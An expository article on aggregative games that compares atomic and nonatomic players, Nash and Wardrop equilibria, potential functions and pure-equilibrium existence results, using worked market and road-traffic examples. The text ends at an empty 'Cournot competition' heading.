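# Atomic and nonatomic players in aggregative games: how a player's weight changes equilibrium

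## What does it mean for a player to have weight?

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, usually their total or average. The aggregate is therefore all a player needs to know about the others, whereas in other games it can also matter which player took which action.

The standard example of an aggregative game is a market in which several firms produce a uniform good. The price falls as their total output rises, and each firm's profit depends on its own output and on that price. In road traffic, another example, a driver's journey time depends on the chosen road and on how many vehicles use it, regardless of who drives them. The market has a single aggregate, total output, while a road network has one for each road.

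Players in either setting can differ in size. A producer with half the market raises the price noticeably by cutting output, and a sensible producer takes this into account when deciding how much to make. A farm with a millionth of the market has almost no effect on the price, so it has little reason to consider it. Game theorists call the large producer an atomic player and idealise the farm as a nonatomic one. The two kinds of player can lead to different equilibria even when demand, costs and total capacity are the same.

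What separates them is weight. Write x_i for the action of player i and w_i for the player's weight, the share of the population that the player controls. The aggregate is the weighted sum X = Σ w_i x_i. If player i raises x_i by one unit and nobody else reacts, X rises by w_i, so weight is also the rate at which a player's action moves the aggregate. With M equal players each weight is 1/M and X is the average action. An atomic player has positive weight; a nonatomic player has weight zero and belongs to a continuum of such players. (Economists and traffic researchers often work with the product w_i x_i, the player's whole output or whole load, and call that the action. The content is the same.)

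Suppose, for example, that the firms in a small market have weights that add up to 1, and that the price is 90 − X. A firm that chooses x earns x(90 − X) − x²/2 per unit of its weight, where the first term is revenue and the second is production cost. If there are ten equal firms, each of weight 0.1, and all choose x = 45, then X and the price are both 45. If one firm drops to 40, X falls by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the price rises to 45.5. If there were a million equal firms instead, the same change by one firm would raise the price by five millionths.

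### Atoms and the continuum

The term "atom" comes from measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to sets, where it means a set of positive measure that contains no subset of smaller positive measure. In everyday usage, by contrast, an atom is something tiny. *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) gives as the best example a "mass point", a single point that carries positive measure by itself. *Atoms Revisited*, a page on the history of economic thought from the HET Website, describes the atom as a "big player", a single indivisible person with positive measure. A firm with a tenth of the market fits this description as long as one management runs it, since no part of the firm decides on its own.

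The interval [0,1], with length as its measure, has no atoms. A single point is not an atom because its length is zero. A set A of positive length is not an atom either, because it can be split into two smaller sets of positive length. As a cut slides from 0 to 1, the length of the part of A to its left grows continuously from zero to the full length of A, so at some position the cut divides A exactly in half.

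Aumann let each point of this interval represent one trader. Totals then become integrals, and changing a function at a single point does not change its integral, so one trader's actions do not affect the aggregate at all. Aumann added that any other measure space without atoms would work just as well. The absence of atoms is the condition that leaves each individual with no influence.

A population in which every player has weight zero must contain a continuum of players to have positive total weight. A countably infinite population is not enough, because its total weight is the sum of its members' weights, and a sum of zeros is zero. Players with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on form an infinite population of total weight 1, but every one of them is atomic.

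An atom of the population measure is a large player only if a single decision-maker controls its mass. In *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, Milchtaich (2000) studied games in which the payoff from an action falls as more players choose it. In the large version of these games, the population measure may have atoms even though no player has any weight. Each atom is a "representative player" that stands for a mass of identical individuals of weight zero who choose independently.

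### Two equilibrium conditions

An equilibrium is a profile of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. In an aggregative game this leaves something open, namely what happens to the aggregate when a player considers a deviation. Write u_i(x_i, X) for player i's payoff. A profile is a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, if for every player i and every available action y

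u_i(x_i, X) ≥ u_i(y, X + w_i(y − x_i)).

It is a Wardrop equilibrium if for every player i and every available action y

u_i(x_i, X) ≥ u_i(y, X).

The name "Wardrop" comes from Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), a paper partly about how traffic divides among alternative roads. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) compares the Nash and Wardrop definitions for a population of M equal agents, with costs in place of payoffs. They differ only in the last term, where the aggregate changes with the deviation under the Nash condition but stays fixed under the Wardrop condition. For a player of weight zero, the two inequalities are identical.

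When all ten firms choose 45, each earns 45 × 45 − 45²/2 = 1012.5 per unit of weight. If the price stayed at 45, a firm that dropped to 40 would earn 1800 − 800 = 1000, and no other action would do better than 45, so the profile is a Wardrop equilibrium. But dropping to 40 raises the price to 45.5, and the firm earns 1820 − 800 = 1020, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

The profile is close to a Nash equilibrium, though. The firm's best deviation, to 41.25, gains it a little over 8.4 per unit of weight, less than one per cent of what it already earns. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium when no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so this one is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 8.44.

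For a continuum of players, the definition needs two technical additions. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, place the players on [0,1] and require the Wardrop inequality to hold for almost all of them, meaning all except a set of length zero. Players in that set cannot change the aggregate. The profile must also be measurable, meaning regular enough for the integral that defines the aggregate to exist.

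Paccagnan and colleagues apply the Wardrop condition to a finite number of agents, each with weight 1/M, rather than to a continuum. Jacquot and Wan point to this usage in earlier work, where an atomic player treats the aggregate as beyond her influence although it is not, and they distinguish it from their own subject. "Wardrop equilibrium" can therefore describe either a population in which no player can move the aggregate or a way of reasoning in which players ignore their influence on it. Ignoring that influence may be a harmless simplification in a large population, but in a market of two firms it is a mistake that costs each of them money.

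Economists had encountered the same ambiguity before. Aumann quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who justified the usual theory of competitive markets by supposing that each participant is "of the opinion" that his own trades do not affect prices. This opinion is false when there are finitely many traders, so Aumann preferred a model in which it is true.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

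A player's weight is how much of the population that player controls. When the options are separate, like roads, it also matters whether the player may split that weight among them. Jacquot and Wan sort routing games, which model traffic on a network, into three categories on this basis. A few haulage companies can illustrate all three.

Suppose lorries of total weight 1 travel on two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals its load. In the nonatomic model, every lorry has an independent driver of weight zero who takes the quicker road. At equilibrium, each road carries a load of one half.

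Now suppose three companies each own a third of the lorries. In the atomic splittable model, a company may split its fleet between the two roads, and it minimises the fleet's total delay. Each company divides its fleet evenly, so each road again carries half the traffic. The result is the same because the roads are symmetric. Independent drivers and companies can produce the same traffic patterns, but a company also counts the delay that each of its lorries causes the rest of its fleet, which generally leads to a different division on unequal roads.

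In the atomic unsplittable model, each company must send its whole fleet down one road. Three fleets cannot divide evenly over two roads, so two of them share one road and have a delay of 2/3, while the third has a delay of 1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a company that left the crowded road would raise the load on the other road to 2/3 and gain nothing. It is not a Wardrop equilibrium, because the emptier road has a shorter delay at the current loads. Together with the ten-firm example, which is a Wardrop equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, this shows that with atomic players neither condition implies the other.

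The question of splitting does not arise in the market example, where each firm simply picks a number.

People also confuse the players' weight with their number. Ten firms may each have a tenth of the market, or one may have 91 per cent and the other nine 1 per cent each. Both markets have ten firms, but in the second, the largest firm's decisions dominate the price and the other firms' decisions hardly affect it.

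Adding players is also different from making them smaller. A new firm with its own plant lowers the existing firms' shares and adds productive capacity, so either could cause a later change in price. Milchtaich avoids this problem by using m-replicas, in which m copies replace each of the n original players and each copy has 1/m of the original's weight. The number of players rises from n to nm while the total weight and the mix of preferences stay the same. The market example also keeps the total weight fixed, at 1, so comparing two firms with two hundred equal firms isolates the effect of weight.

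### Where the two traditions come from

The atomic version is much older. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, first published in 1838, Cournot imagined two proprietors who own identical springs and sell the water in one market. If they sell quantities D₁ and D₂, the price is f(D₁ + D₂) and the first owner's income is D₁ f(D₁ + D₂). In equilibrium, each owner's output maximizes his income given the other's output. In modern terms, this is a Nash equilibrium of an aggregative game with two atomic players. Cournot then extended the model to n producers and found that, with no production costs, the price approaches zero as n grows.

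The next chapter of the *Researches* contains an early form of the nonatomic idea. Cournot supposes that each producer's output is so small, relative both to total output and to the response of demand to price, that removing it would not appreciably change the price. A term for the producer's own output then drops out of each producer's equation, and each produces until one more unit costs as much as it sells for. Cournot treats this step as an approximation. The number of producers is still finite, and he says only that neglecting the term causes no noticeable error.

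Wardrop, working in traffic engineering, wanted to predict how a given flow of vehicles would divide among several routes when the speed on each depends on the flow. Under his first criterion, all routes in use have equal journey times, which are shorter than a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. He thought this likely in practice, since traffic might be expected to settle where no driver could save time by switching routes. His second criterion, the lowest average journey time, describes the most efficient arrangement. Wardrop treated the flow on each route as a continuous quantity, and his first criterion does not include one driver's effect on journey time.

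Aumann supplied the mathematics that makes this omission exact, although he was studying the exchange of goods, not traffic. He defended the continuum by comparing it to fluid mechanics, which treats a finite number of molecules as a continuous substance because the calculations would otherwise be hopeless. But a company like General Motors is too large to treat as negligible, and Aumann suggested that many real markets call for a mixed model, with a continuum of small traders and a few who are individually significant.

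The general concept of an aggregative game goes back to Reinhard Selten's *Preispolitik der Mehrproduktenunternehmung in der statischen Theorie* (1970), which deals with the pricing policy of firms that sell several products. Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Aumann's continuum from markets to noncooperative games in general, and Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibrium to players without weight.

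## How does weight change what a player wants to do?

For small deviations, the Nash and Wardrop conditions differ by one term, whose size depends on the player's weight.

Early traffic modelers deliberately left the term out. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) assumed that road users take traffic conditions as given, regardless of their own choices. They mentioned two exceptions, large trucking companies near their terminals and the armed forces, and suggested that a modified model could handle them.

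### The cost of slowing down your own lorries

Suppose the journey time on a road is c(X) when its total load is X. Here x_i is player i's whole load, which is weight times action in the earlier notation, so X is the sum of the x_i. A driver of weight zero choosing between roads only has to compare their values of c(X).

A haulage company with load x_i on the road has a total travel time of x_i c(X). If the company adds a small load h, the new lorries take c(X) each, which comes to h c(X). They also slow the road by h c'(X), where c' is the slope of c, and the lorries that the company already has there lose x_i h c'(X) between them. Per unit of added load, the company's cost is

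c(X) + x_i c'(X).

This is the company's marginal cost. Its second part, the own-effect term, is the amount by which the added load raises the cost of the company's other load. A driver of weight zero has no other load, so only c(X) remains.

An example with two roads shows the term's effect. Road A takes X_A hours and road B takes X_B + 1/2 hours, where X_A and X_B are the loads on the two roads and sum to 1. Independent drivers spread out until both roads take the same time, which happens when A carries 3/4 of the traffic and B carries 1/4. Every journey then takes 45 minutes.

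Now suppose two companies each own half the lorries. At the Nash equilibrium, each puts a load of 1/3 on A and 1/6 on B, so A carries 2/3 of the traffic and takes 40 minutes, while B takes 50. An independent driver on B would switch to A. A company that moves a small load from B to A saves ten minutes per unit moved, plus another ten because its remaining lorries on B speed up. But its lorries already on A lose a total of twenty minutes per unit moved, so the company gains nothing.

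The same comparison works on any network. According to *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018), a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every path a player uses is a shortest path by that player's own marginal costs. A large and a small company can therefore differ on which of two routes has the lower marginal cost, even though both face the same travel times. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, model freight companies that choose routes for their shipments.

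A company still ignores the delay that its lorries cause to everyone else. One more unit of load on a road delays its users by X c'(X) in total, and the company counts only x_i c'(X) of this, so a company with half the load counts half the delay. Economists have long proposed a toll to make drivers count all of it. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, trace the idea through the 1950s, when it took the form of a charge equal to each driver's contribution to the costs of others. The own-effect term works like a partial toll of this kind, except that the company pays nothing.

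### The market example in full

In the market example x_i is again output per unit of weight, and firm i earns x_i(90 − X) − x_i²/2 on each unit of its weight. If the firm raises x_i slightly, each extra unit sells for 90 − X and costs x_i to produce. The change also raises X by w_i for every unit of x_i, which lowers the price of everything the firm sells and loses it w_i x_i. At the firm's best choice the gain equals the two costs:

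90 − X = x_i + w_i x_i, so x_i = (90 − X)/(1 + w_i).

If the price is p, a firm of weight zero supplies p, a firm with a tenth of the market supplies 10p/11, and a firm with half the market supplies 2p/3. To find the price itself, multiply each x_i by w_i and add up. This gives X = (90 − X)S, where S is the sum of w_i/(1 + w_i) over all the firms, and therefore

X = 90S/(1 + S).

With n equal firms, S is n/(n + 1). In a continuum, w_i vanishes from the denominator and S equals the total weight, 1.

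| Firms | Weight of each | Total supply X | Price | Own-effect term w_i x_i | Payoff per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1350 |
| Two equal | 0.5 | 36 | 54 | 18 | 1296 |
| Ten equal | 0.1 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 4.3 | 1102 |
| Continuum | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1012.5 |

Demand, technology and total capacity are the same in every row, yet supply rises by half from the first row to the last. The own-effect term equals the gap between the price and the cost of producing the last unit. A firm of weight zero produces until that gap closes, but a heavier firm stops earlier because the last few units would lower the price and lose it more on its other sales than they would gain.

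The ten firms would all earn more if they each supplied 30, as the single firm does, but they cannot keep to this without an agreement. If nine of them supply 30, the tenth does best by supplying 52.5, which earns it about 1654 per unit of its weight instead of 1350. Its extra output lowers the price, but most of the loss falls on the other firms, which make nine-tenths of the market's sales.

Equilibrium output also differs from what one firm would choose if the others did not adjust. When the other nine supply 45 each, the tenth firm's best choice is 41.25, as calculated in the ε-Nash example. If all ten cut back to 41.25, the price rises to 48.75 and each would rather supply about 44.1. In equilibrium, each supplies 42.9. When one firm produces less, the others have a reason to produce more, so total output falls by less than a single firm's reaction would suggest.

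### Two variational inequalities

A variational inequality expresses both equilibrium conditions in the same form, which makes it easy to see where they part. Paccagnan and colleagues set this out for M players of weight 1/M. Let J_i(x_i, X) be player i's cost, which in the market example is the payoff with its sign reversed. Let Q be the set of feasible profiles, and let F_i(x) be player i's marginal cost at the profile x. A profile x̄ in Q solves the variational inequality if, for every x in Q,

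Σ F_i(x̄)(x_i − x̄_i) ≥ 0.

In words, no feasible change of the profile lowers cost to first order. Mathematicians call F, the list of all the marginal costs, the operator. For a Wardrop equilibrium, F_i is the derivative of J_i in the player's own action with the aggregate held fixed. For a Nash equilibrium the aggregate moves too, at the rate w_i, so the two operators are related by

F_i (Nash) = F_i (Wardrop) + w_i ∂J_i/∂X.

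Both problems use the same set Q. In the market example, the Wardrop operator is x_i + X − 90 and the Nash operator is x_i + X − 90 + w_i x_i. With M equal players, the added term has a factor of 1/M, so it shrinks as the population grows, but this alone doesn't establish how far apart the equilibria are.

A player's weight has no effect on its behaviour as long as a capacity limit stops it before the own-effect term would, so the Wardrop and Nash operators can differ and still give the same equilibrium. Suppose that no firm can supply more than 40 per unit of weight. When ten equal firms all supply 40, the Wardrop operator is −10 and the Nash operator is −6 for each firm. Both are negative, so every firm would like to produce more but can't, and the profile solves both variational inequalities. With two equal firms, the Nash operator at 40 is +10, so each firm wants to cut back, and the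 Nash equilibrium remains at 36, below the limit.

One of the method's two limits concerns constraints that link the players, such as a cap of 40 on total supply instead of on each firm. Suppose that five of ten firms supply 44 and the other five supply 36. This is a Nash equilibrium, because each firm would like to expand but the cap prevents it. It does not solve the variational inequality, because moving output from the first five firms to the other five would lower total cost. The only solution is for all ten to supply 40. Paccagnan and colleagues describe such solutions as the equilibria that split the burden of the shared constraint equally. If no constraint links the players and costs are convex, the solutions and the equilibria are the same.

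The other limit is that a marginal condition identifies a player's best choice only if the player's cost is convex in the player's own action. Because a player of weight zero cannot change X, its travel cost x c(X) is linear in x and so convex. Jacquot and Wan point out that the nonatomic condition therefore needs only increasing journey times, while for atomic players they also assume that journey times are convex. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) makes the slightly weaker assumption that x c(x) is convex. Some such assumption is necessary. If delay on two identical roads rises steeply and then levels off, an even split makes a company's marginal costs equal, but the company may do better to send most of its lorries down one road and keep the other fast for the rest.

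### When one function describes everyone's incentives

The Wardrop equilibrium of nonatomic traffic also minimises a single function, which makes nonatomic traffic much easier to analyse. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) found this function, now known as the Beckmann potential, in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*. It is the sum over all roads of the integral of the journey time c(t) from t = 0 to the load X.

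*Beckmann's mathematical programming formulation*, a page on traffic assignment, gives no intuitive motivation for this function: "It just turns out that it works." One way to picture it is to imagine vehicles joining the road one by one, with each vehicle's journey time recorded as it joins. The integral is the sum of these recorded times. It is smaller than total travel time because the early vehicles' times are recorded before later vehicles slow them down.

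The derivative of the integral is c(X), so moving a little traffic from B to A changes the potential in proportion to the difference between the two journey times. At the minimum, no such move lowers the potential, so no driver can save time by switching roads, which is Wardrop's condition. On the two roads above, the potential is X_A²/2 + X_B²/2 + X_B/2, and with a total load of 1 it is lowest at X_A = 3/4. Finding an equilibrium among countless independent drivers therefore reduces to minimising one convex function. Boyce and colleagues recount that none of the book's reviewers recognised how important this was.

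Players with weight can join a road in the same way, one at a time, each recording its load multiplied by the travel time just after it joins. Suppose one company has load 1, another has load 2, and the travel time equals the total load on the road. If the small company joins first, it records 1 × 1 = 1 and the large one then records 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 7. If the large company joins first, it records 2 × 2 = 4 and the small one then records 1 × 3 = 3. The total is 7 in either order, so it can serve as a potential.

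With a journey time of X², the order in which the companies join the road does matter. Adding each company's change in cost as it joins gives 1 + 18 = 19 if the small company goes first and 8 + 9 = 17 if the large one does. An exact potential is a function that changes by the deviating player's change in cost at every deviation. Such a function would have to rise by both 19 and 17 between the empty road and the full one, so no exact potential exists here.

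Calculus gives the general rule. If the marginal costs of all players are the derivatives of one function, then player j's load must affect player i's marginal cost as strongly as i's load affects j's. On a shared road these two effects are

c'(X) + x_i c''(X) and c'(X) + x_j c''(X),

where c'' measures how fast the slope of c itself changes. They differ by (x_i − x_j)c''(X). When c is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line, c'' is zero and the effects agree. When c curves upwards, extra traffic makes the road more sensitive to load, and this matters more to the company that has more lorries on it. Harks confirms that potentials are unavailable in general for splittable players already with quadratic costs.

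Jacquot and Wan present the existence of an exact potential as a typical illustration of how nonatomic routing differs from the atomic splittable kind. Affine costs are an important exception. If c(X) = aX + b, the potential for splittable players is the Beckmann potential plus (a/2)Σ x_i² for each road. The added sum is largest when one player carries all the traffic. It shrinks towards zero as the same load is divided among more and smaller players. (Players who cannot split their load have potentials under different conditions, which bear on whether they have an equilibrium at all.)

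The market example has a potential for the same reason, since its price is affine in supply. *Congestion Games with Variable Demands* (2010) contains the general result: when players choose how much load to place and costs are affine, the total from letting them join in order, set against the benefits they get from their loads, is an exact potential. For equal firms of weight w that all supply x, it reduces to

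90x − (1 + w/2)x²,

which is highest at x = 90/(2 + w). This gives 30, 36, 42.9 and 45 for the four rows of the table. With w = 1 the function is the single firm's profit. With w = 0 it is 90x − x², the combined gain of buyers and sellers. *Equilibria in Network Constrained Markets with Market Maker* (2025) reports a related result for firms that sell in several markets alongside a market maker. If prices are affine and the market maker's objective is a standard measure of welfare, the game has a potential, and solving a concave optimisation problem yields the equilibrium.

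For aggregative games beyond congestion, Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, gives a condition for an exact potential when the aggregate is a plain sum of actions. In its derivative form, which was already in use for smooth games, the quantity

∂²u_i/∂x_i∂X + ∂²u_i/∂X²

must be the same for all players at every profile. For a player with cost x_i c(X), it is c' + x_i c'' apart from the sign, which brings back the condition for roads. Luckraz's aim is a version for games with finitely many actions, where derivatives do not exist. The finite formula as printed, however, leaves out the shift that the moving player causes in the aggregate. The derivative form takes that shift into account, so it is safer to use. Luckraz's more basic requirement, that the order of two players' moves must not change the sum of their gains, does so too,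 and the totals of 19 and 17 violate that requirement.

In the market, the result of the test can depend on the units. If each firm's action is its whole output and its payoff is its whole profit, the quantity is −1 for every firm, and an exact potential exists whatever the weights. If payoffs and outputs are measured per unit of weight, a large firm affects a small firm's marginal payoff more than the small firm affects the large one's, and the test fails. Each firm's best output is the same in both cases, because multiplying its payoff by a positive number does not change its best choice.

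A potential can also fail to exist for reasons other than weight. The Beckmann potential requires that all drivers on a road face the same journey time and that this time depends on traffic symmetrically. If lorries slow cars down more than cars slow lorries down, the symmetry fails even when every driver has weight zero. Boyce and colleagues describe how traffic researchers turned around 1980 to variational inequalities, which do not require symmetry, to handle such cases. Paccagnan and colleagues use them for a similar reason. In both of their applications, electric car charging and route choice, the Wardrop operator comes from a potential but the Nash operator does not.

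Equilibria are harder to compute without a potential. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, noted that efficient algorithms for splittable players then existed only for affine costs and for symmetric players. The difference (x_i − x_j)c'' is zero in both cases, because affine costs have c'' = 0 and symmetric players have equal loads at equilibrium. The paper added algorithms for general convex costs on parallel roads, but Harks still considers the understanding of nonlinear costs incomplete in 2026.

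For completely symmetric companies, Cominetti and colleagues characterise the Nash equilibrium by means of a potential function. A function of this kind follows directly from the marginal costs. With n identical companies, each has a load of X/n on every road at a symmetric equilibrium, so its marginal cost there is c(X) + X c'(X)/n. This is the derivative of

(1/n) X c(X) + (1 − 1/n) ∫c,

with the integral running from 0 to X as before. The function is a weighted average of total travel time and the Beckmann potential. A single company minimises travel time alone, and as n grows the Beckmann potential takes over. Unlike an exact potential, the function locates the equilibrium without matching what each company gains or loses when it deviates by itself.

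Where no exact potential exists, an approximate one may still be useful. An α-potential is a function whose changes match every deviating player's change in cost to within an error of α. For the two companies on the road with journey time X², α must be at least 1/2, because the errors from four deviations must add up to the difference of 2 between 19 and 17. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (Guo, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in games that unfold randomly over time, the error tends to zero as the number of players N grows exactly when the limiting game with infinitely many players meets the standard conditions for a potential. It also gives an example in which the limit has an exact potential although the finite games have none. Congestion games show the same tendency, because (x_i − x_j)c'' is at most the largest single load times the size of c'', and that load shrinks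 as the players get smaller.

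## Does an equilibrium always exist?

A game with a potential has an equilibrium wherever the potential is at its best value. Many aggregative games have no potential, and whether they have an equilibrium depends on how the players respond to the aggregate.

An equilibrium is pure if each player settles on one action, and mixed if players may pick their actions at random. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has a mixed equilibrium. But few firms choose their output at random, so most of the research concerns pure equilibria, which may not exist.

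### Why a continuum helps

Suppose each firm in the market example also pays a set-up cost of 1250 per unit of weight if it produces anything. At a price of p, a firm of weight zero that produces still supplies p, which earns it p²/2 before the set-up cost. It therefore produces if the price is above 50 and shuts down if below. At exactly 50, it is indifferent between supplying 50 and nothing.

In equilibrium, the firms cannot all choose the same output. If they all produced, the price would be 45 and each would lose money. If none did, the price would be 90 and all of them would want to start. For the price to be 50, total supply has to be 40, but no firm wants to supply 40. A continuum of firms can reach this total if four-fifths of them supply 50 and the rest supply nothing. No firm can then do better by changing its output.

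A set of numbers is convex if it contains every number between any two of its members. At a price of 50, a firm's best outputs are 0 and 50 but nothing in between, so they do not form a convex set. In a continuum of firms with no atoms, any fraction can choose 50 while the rest choose 0. The population's average output can therefore be any number from 0 to 50, and these averages do form a convex set. Three equal firms could only produce averages of 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50.

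The general proof applies this idea to every possible aggregate X, collecting all the averages that can result when every player chooses a best action given X. Each collection is convex. If payoffs are continuous, actions that stay best as X approaches some value are also best at that value. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some X belongs to its own collection, and this X is an equilibrium aggregate.

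Schmeidler's 1973 theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if the players form the interval [0,1], share a finite set of actions, and have payoffs that meet two conditions. Each payoff must depend continuously on the player's own action and on the shares of the population that choose each action, and payoffs must vary measurably from player to player. The standard example in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) is commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into the city. If payoffs can also depend on exactly who does what, only a mixed equilibrium is guaranteed.

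Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, gave a short proof for payoffs that depend on the player's own action and the average response. Rath then extended the result from finite action sets to compact subsets of Rⁿ, which are closed and bounded sets of numbers or lists of numbers. Such a set need not be convex. For example, it could consist of zero and all outputs from 10 to 90, which keeps payoffs continuous even with a set-up cost. Jacquot and Wan use Rath's theorem to show that nonatomic routing games have a Wardrop equilibrium. This step requires only that journey times be continuous.

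Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a Theorem of Schmeidler*, reached a more general result by redefining an equilibrium as a distribution, which gives the fraction of players who have a certain payoff function and choose a certain action. As stated in Carmona (2005), *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell*, the theorem is that an equilibrium distribution exists whenever the action set is compact and payoffs are continuous. The distribution does not specify which player takes which action. Carmona shows that actions can always be assigned to individual players if there are countably many actions or countably many different payoff functions.

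### Matchers and mismatchers

Suppose each player in a population chooses x = 0 or x = 1, and let X be the share who choose 1. Half the players are matchers, who want to be in the majority and have the payoff (2x − 1)(X − 1/2). The other half are mismatchers, who want to be in the minority and have the same payoff with the opposite sign.

In the continuum, every profile with X = 1/2 is an equilibrium. All payoffs are then zero, and no player can change X, so no player gains by deviating. No other equilibrium exists. If X were above 1/2, all the matchers would choose 1 and all the mismatchers 0, which would make X equal to 1/2.

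Now suppose there are M equal players, where M is even and half of them are matchers. If a matcher switches sides at X = 1/2, X changes by 1/M, which creates a small majority on the matcher's new side. The matcher gains 1/M, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that X = 1/2 + k/M, with k at least 1. A matcher who plays 0 earns −k/M and would earn (k + 1)/M by switching to 1, so in equilibrium every matcher plays 1. A mismatcher who plays 1 also earns −k/M and would earn (k − 1)/M by switching to 0, so every mismatcher plays 0. But then X is 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for X below 1/2, so the game has no pure equilibrium for any even M, however large.

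With M = 2 this is a form of matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. There is still none as M grows, but its absence matters less, because at X = 1/2 a matcher can gain only 1/M by switching and a mismatcher would lose. The profile is therefore a 1/M-Nash equilibrium. With a thousand players the possible gain is 0.001, while payoffs range from −1/2 to 1/2. The finite game also has an exact mixed equilibrium in which every player tosses a fair coin.

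In *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, Carmona and Podczeck (2021) point out that some mixes of payoff functions rule out a pure equilibrium no matter how many players there are. But they prove that typical large games do have exact pure equilibria in their model, where actions vary continuously and payoffs are smooth.

The matcher example is fragile too. If half of the matchers get a bonus of 0.01 for choosing 1 and the other half get the same bonus for choosing 0, there is an exact equilibrium for any M that is divisible by four and at least 100. Each matcher chooses the action that earns the bonus, and the mismatchers divide equally, so X is 1/2. A matcher who switches gains 1/M but loses 0.01, which is at least as large.

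### When a continuum is not enough

If there are infinitely many actions and payoffs depend on the whole distribution of actions, not just on an average, a population may be unable to divide among the actions as an equilibrium requires. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) describes a game in which each player i is a point of [0,1], chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and receives −(a + i)²(a − i)². The player's best actions are i and −i.

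No measurable profile can split the players evenly, with half of those near each i choosing the positive number. The players who choose the positive number would have to fill exactly half of every interval, however short, but any measurable set of positive length fills almost all of some short interval.

This game still has equilibria, since every player can choose i. Other games have none because, given their payoffs, an equilibrium would require the population to divide in a way that it cannot. In *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in games with a continuum*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1997) used counterexamples to show that the strict limits on the number of actions cannot be relaxed, which settled questions open since Schmeidler's paper. According to Carmona, their examples have an equilibrium distribution in Mas-Colell's sense, but no assignment of actions to players produces it.

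Even with only two actions, an equilibrium can fail to exist if players care about who chooses each action. Khan, Rath and colleagues give an example in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*. Players of all ages choose heads or tails, and each wants to offset the majority among those who are younger. In an equilibrium, the surplus of heads over tails among players below a given age would start at zero and stay there as that age increased, because players would choose tails whenever it was positive and heads whenever it was negative. Heads and tails would then have to balance exactly in every age interval, which no measurable profile achieves.

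Finite versions of the age game have pure equilibria, since players can alternate between heads and tails in order of age. The matcher game, by contrast, has an equilibrium in the continuum but none in its finite versions. Rath's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium in the continuum when payoffs are continuous and depend on finitely many aggregates. It does not apply to the age game because players there respond to infinitely many aggregates, one for each age.

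A richer set of players also solves the problem. If each i stands for an interval of identical players, half of them can choose i and the other half −i. More generally, He and colleagues prove that a necessary and sufficient condition is that every sizeable group of players can divide in ways that their payoff functions alone do not determine.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley raised another objection to the interval with Schmeidler in the early 1970s. Many conceivable profiles are not measurable, so the payoffs may be undefined when players deviate from equilibrium. Measurability also makes neighbouring players act somewhat alike, although they are supposed to decide independently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid both problems by assigning a weight to every set of players. To do so, they give up countable additivity, the rule that the weight of an infinite sequence of separate groups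 is the sum of the groups' weights.

Without that rule, even a countable population can consist of players of weight zero. Number the players 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the weight of a group be its long-run frequency in the sequence, so that the even-numbered players together have weight 1/2. An exact equilibrium may then fail to exist. Suppose player n chooses x to be 0 or 1 and receives x(1/n − X). If X is positive, only finitely many players want to choose 1, which makes X zero. If X is zero, everyone wants to choose 1, which makes X one.

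The game still has approximate equilibria. If the first thousand players choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0, X is zero and nobody can gain as much as 0.001 by switching. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, ε-Nash equilibria exist for every positive ε. In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) instead no longer require the players' random choices to be countably additive. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has a mixed equilibrium, whatever its set of players. They have not yet fully worked out how these equilibria relate to those of Schmeidler's continuum.

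### Large players with convex costs

An atomic player cannot split across actions as a crowd can, so the convexity has to come from the player's own cost. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a convex and compact set and has a cost that is continuous in everyone's actions and convex in the player's own action. If two actions both minimize a convex cost, so does every action between them. Each player's best actions therefore form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

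A splittable player with load x on a road has the cost x c(X), which is convex in x if

2c'(X) + x c''(X) ≥ 0.

When journey times are increasing and convex, this condition always holds. Jacquot and Wan use Rosen's theorem to show that a game with atomic players then has an equilibrium.

Where journey times level off, the condition may depend on the player's size. If c(X) = 1 − e^(−X), the left side is (2 − x)e^(−X), which is negative once a company's load x exceeds 2. Costs on this road are therefore convex for small companies but not for a large one.

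### Cournot competition

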